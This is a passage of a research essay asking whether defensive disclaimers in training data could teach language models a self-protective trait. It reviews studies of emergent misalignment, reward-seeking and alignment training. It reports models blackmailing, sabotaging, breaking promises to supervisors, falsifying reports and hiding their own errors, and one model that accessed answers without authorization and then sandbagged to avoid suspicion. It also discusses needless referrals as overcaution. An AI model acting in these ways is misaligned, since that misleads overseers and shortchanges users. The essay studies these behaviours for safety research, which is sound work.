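The scattered version matters because any corpus with more hedges should produce a model that hedges more. Only the defensive version links the hedges to liability. Researchers should train several models on each version, since chance differences between training runs can also affect the results.

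Pretraining trains a model to reproduce patterns like these, so finding them in its new X-ray reports would be unsurprising. The researchers could learn more by asking the models about patients with chest pain or tenants with legal problems, if the artificial reports covered neither. If the model trained on defensive reports hedged more in those cases when someone could be sued, it would have learned something more general than radiologists' phrasing. The researchers could then give all the models identical post-training and repeat the questions. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest that the corpus matters little for finished chatbots, at least under that kind of post-training.

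Such an experiment could show that the corpus route is possible, but the artificial reports would make liability much easier to notice than it is in real text. Researchers could mix the reports into ordinary web pages at 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the total to find the smallest share that still has an effect. They could also remove defensive wording from an open corpus such as Dolma 3 and retrain a model on it, much as researchers removed references to earlier scans from X-ray reports.

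Deleting whole documents would be a poor way to remove defensive hedges from a training corpus, because the model would also lose medical and legal knowledge, which might give it more reason to be unsure. Rewriting sentences would preserve more of that knowledge, but someone would first have to decide which hedges were defensive. If a language model did the rewriting, it might also remove honest hedges, as models often do when they paraphrase radiology reports. To help separate the effect of removing defensive text from the effect of rewriting, the same model could rewrite an equal number of sentences in a second copy of the corpus without targeting defensive ones.

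## Whether self-protective caution can become a character trait

A model trained on defensive X-ray reports might hedge too much and still be completely open about its own mistakes. It would be more worrying if the model learned to put its own protection first. For example, it might accidentally delete a customer's file while working on software and leave this out of its report, even though its training never mentioned files.

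A surface habit is a tendency to use certain words in certain contexts, such as adding a referral after every health question. A trait affects choices in many situations, including ones where those words never appear.

### Anthropic's argument

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, argues that caution could become a trait. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Someone who already sees a therapist every week, for instance, may only want help with a eulogy. Askell and colleagues warn that such a rule might lead Claude to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs, and that this trait could generalize poorly.

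The warning rests on a broader belief that even narrow training often changes Claude's understanding of who it is. Askell and colleagues call this their "present understanding" and cite no experiment on referrals or hedges to support it, so their warning is a developer's prediction. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to avoid excess caution, since it needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate.

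When Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026, it promised to keep an up-to-date version online. The online version's preface is almost identical to January's, and the company doesn't appear to have announced a later edition.

The argument depends on the unusual cases. Suppose a model in training treats each example as evidence about what kind of assistant it is, much as it can infer an author's aims from a text. It starts with three equally likely possibilities. An assistant that cares about the person gives a referral in 95% of the cases where one helps and 5% of the cases where it doesn't. An assistant that protects itself always gives one, as does an assistant that simply follows a rule. The table uses these invented figures to show how likely each kind of assistant would be after a single example.

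| Kind of assistant | After a helpful referral | After an unhelpful referral |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the person | 32% | 2% |
| Covers itself | 34% | 49% |
| Follows a rule | 34% | 49% |

A helpful referral reveals almost nothing about the assistant's motive. An unhelpful one makes care for the user a very unlikely motive, but it fits obedience just as well as self-protection. The model will become self-protective only if something else, such as other training text or associations it already had, makes that interpretation more likely.

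### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change broad behavior comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned chat models (trained them further) on a small set of answers containing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

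Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The second result matters more for referrals because it suggests that an example's apparent purpose affects what a model learns from it. Insecure code serves the reader when it is part of a security lesson, but not when it is slipped into someone's program.

Other harmful examples can produce the same effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists incorrect medical advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). One explanation is that the model generalizes from the examples to an "evil" persona. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports each gave 1,344 answers to prompts outside their subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the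 time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%, so all three usually behaved acceptably.

The effect also varies between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. What a model learns from harmful examples therefore seems to depend partly on associations it already has. A model that already connects stock referrals with people covering themselves might be more likely to develop the trait.

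Superficial features of the examples can distort such results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. Disclaimers make answers longer, so an experiment on them would also need to control for length.

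Training on disclaimers resembles these experiments only loosely. Wrong medical advice can injure someone, but "I am not a doctor" is true and a referral is often useful, so most disclaimers and referrals are closer to the benign data that had no effect. An unhelpful referral given to someone in distress is more like the harmful data, though it usually does much less harm than insecure code or wrong medical advice.

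A few bad examples could matter even in a large set of good ones. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to choose crews for fictional trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They trained one model on many documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, the figure was 13%.

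Helpful referrals are like the ambiguous examples, because a caring assistant and a self-protective one would both give them. Unhelpful referrals are like the 164 replacements and could have an effect out of proportion to their number. But the dispatcher experiment measured choices on the same kind of task the model had trained on, so it doesn't show that a few unhelpful referrals would change how a model reports a programming error.

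### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has tested whether explaining good behavior makes it carry over to more situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for crimes. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

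The researchers then wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations were less similar to the tests than the temptation examples were, yet they worked as well as a set of those examples about 28 times as large. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

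Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of ordinary advice to people changed what the model did when it acted on its own, which supports one part of the constitution's argument. Many examples of empty referrals might also affect its conduct. But the study tested whether good examples reduce serious misconduct, not whether formulaic caution causes it, and it didn't measure hedges. Of the behaviors tested, framing someone for crimes is the most like shifting blame, but the main figures combine its results with those for blackmail and sabotage.

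The small effect of the unexplained examples is also a reason to doubt the argument. If 10,000 examples of good conduct had little effect in very similar situations, a few thousand unexplained disclaimers might not shape a model's character either.

Explanations can determine what a model learns from identical examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and it later favored cheaper art and transportation. The other had first been trained on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture, and it later took more pro-American political positions.

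The same referrals might teach a model concern for the patient or for the company, depending on what else it has read. Models may learn from public text that referrals protect the company, since lawyers and journalists have described chatbot disclaimers as protection against liability. A developer could counter this by explaining when a referral helps the patient.

The same researchers also compared training on bare rules with training on explained ones. A Qwen2.5 model trained on bare rules twisted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the rules were more detailed and 2% when they were explained. A model that cited a ban on medical advice to avoid admitting a mistake would be doing something similar, although the experiment didn't test that.

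Training a model on health conversations can affect its behavior in other subjects too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared two OpenAI models trained identically for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one model was trained on health conversations and rewarded for good conduct, such as being truthful and avoiding unnecessary risk. It improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks.

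This experiment is the closest to disclaimer training in subject matter, but it rewarded nearly the opposite of empty caution. In one sample answer from the broader project, the assistant withdraws a claim about a Crohn's disease trial because it can't verify that the trial exists. If rewarding such admissions makes a model more honest elsewhere, rewarding evasive answers might make it less honest, but the experiment didn't test this.

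Researchers disagree about how long traits learned from documents last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the harm from documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Traits learned from chats may last longer. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats gave it traits that also appeared in unfamiliar settings. The chat results are more relevant to disclaimers, which developers usually teach through chats and ratings.

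### Hedging to satisfy a grader

A model could also become self-protective by learning to please whatever scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

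Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although using the tool would let it finish the task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar pattern when models could falsify reports to a regulator. In choices about programming style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between users and developers changed much less. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

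The study didn't test hedges, but a model like the late version might hedge when its user needed a plain answer, because it predicted that the grader would penalize confident mistakes. The hedge would be self-protective in a limited sense, with the penalty serving as blame. If the grader simply rewarded the word "possibly", the hedge would be closer to flattery, since the model would have reason to use it even when there was no chance of a mistake.

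Højmark and colleagues distinguish between models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect something else, for example by avoiding modification. Only the second kind has a motive like that of a doctor who fears losing a license. The experiment can't separate the two, because both would follow the grader's preferences. They might behave differently if the grader lost all power over them, because a model that sought approval only for protection would no longer need it.

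Many reward models and AI judges penalize hedges, so a model that tries to please them may leave out honest hedges rather than become more cautious. Researchers could test whether a model hedges to please its grader by teaching one copy that the grader punishes confident mistakes while users want plain answers, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy hedged more at the same level of internal confidence, its hedges would depend on the grader rather than the user.

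### Wording without a motive

A model that ends every health answer with a referral may have learned only to end health answers that way. This explanation is simpler than a concern for protecting itself, and it fits the same training examples. Developers also seem able to change such wording quickly, as the loss of GPT-4o's mammogram disclaimers suggests, although nobody measured whether the model also became more or less willing to admit mistakes.

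The dispatcher experiment shows how far a model's words and conduct can diverge. When Baines and colleagues asked the two models about the charter, both endorsed it at about the same rate, although only one usually followed it. After reinforcement learning, another model often used the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it exactly, but then chose profit. A model may therefore protect itself at users' expense even if it says it cares about them. Adding a disclaimer to every answer also doesn't rule out being frank about errors.

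Teaching part of a character doesn't reliably produce the rest of it either. Baines and colleagues gave models documents about all seven of the charter's rules but practice with only five. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, versus 19% for a version without the documents. For a second model, the figures were 37% and 26%. If documents about a rule have such a limited effect without practice, a model that practices only unhelpful referrals may not learn to hide errors. But the charter's rules were fairly specific, and a general concern for self-protection might spread more easily to other behavior.

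### Testing for the trait outside medicine and law

Researchers can tell a trait from a surface habit by looking for situations where a self-protective model would act differently even if it used no cautious phrases.

| Situation | Surface habit | Self-protective trait |
|---|---|---|
| The model deletes a file while fixing a program | Reports the deletion | Omits it or describes it vaguely |
| A budget contains an error made by the model or a colleague | Reports both equally often | Reports its own less often |
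| A trip goes wrong after the model and the user both made mistakes | Describes both fairly | Puts most of the blame on the user |
| The user says that mistakes won't count against anyone | Reports as many errors as before | Reports more of its own errors |

Some models already conceal misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This happened outside medicine and law, but nothing connects it to training on disclaimers.

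To look for a connection, researchers could train four copies of one model on health conversations that differ only in their referrals. One copy's conversations would include referrals only where they help, and the other three copies' would include them every time. Two of those three would first be trained on documents explaining the referrals, one as help for the patient and the other as protection for the company. The researchers would match the lengths of the answers and then test all four copies on questions about budgets, software and travel plans.

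The most informative comparison would be between how often the model reports its own errors and how often it reports a colleague's. Suppose the copy trained on selective referrals reports 90% of a colleague's errors and 85% of its own, while the copy trained on constant referrals reports 90% and 60%. The gap is 5 points for the first copy and 30 for the second, which suggests that the second is protecting itself. If the second copy reported 60% of both, it would be less forthcoming but not especially self-protective. If it added "consult a professional" to a travel plan but still reported errors as often as the first copy, only the cautious wording would have spread.

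A larger gap could also mean that the model expects graders to mark down admitted mistakes. Researchers could test this by using the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach the model that graders reward such admissions, then checking whether the gap closes.
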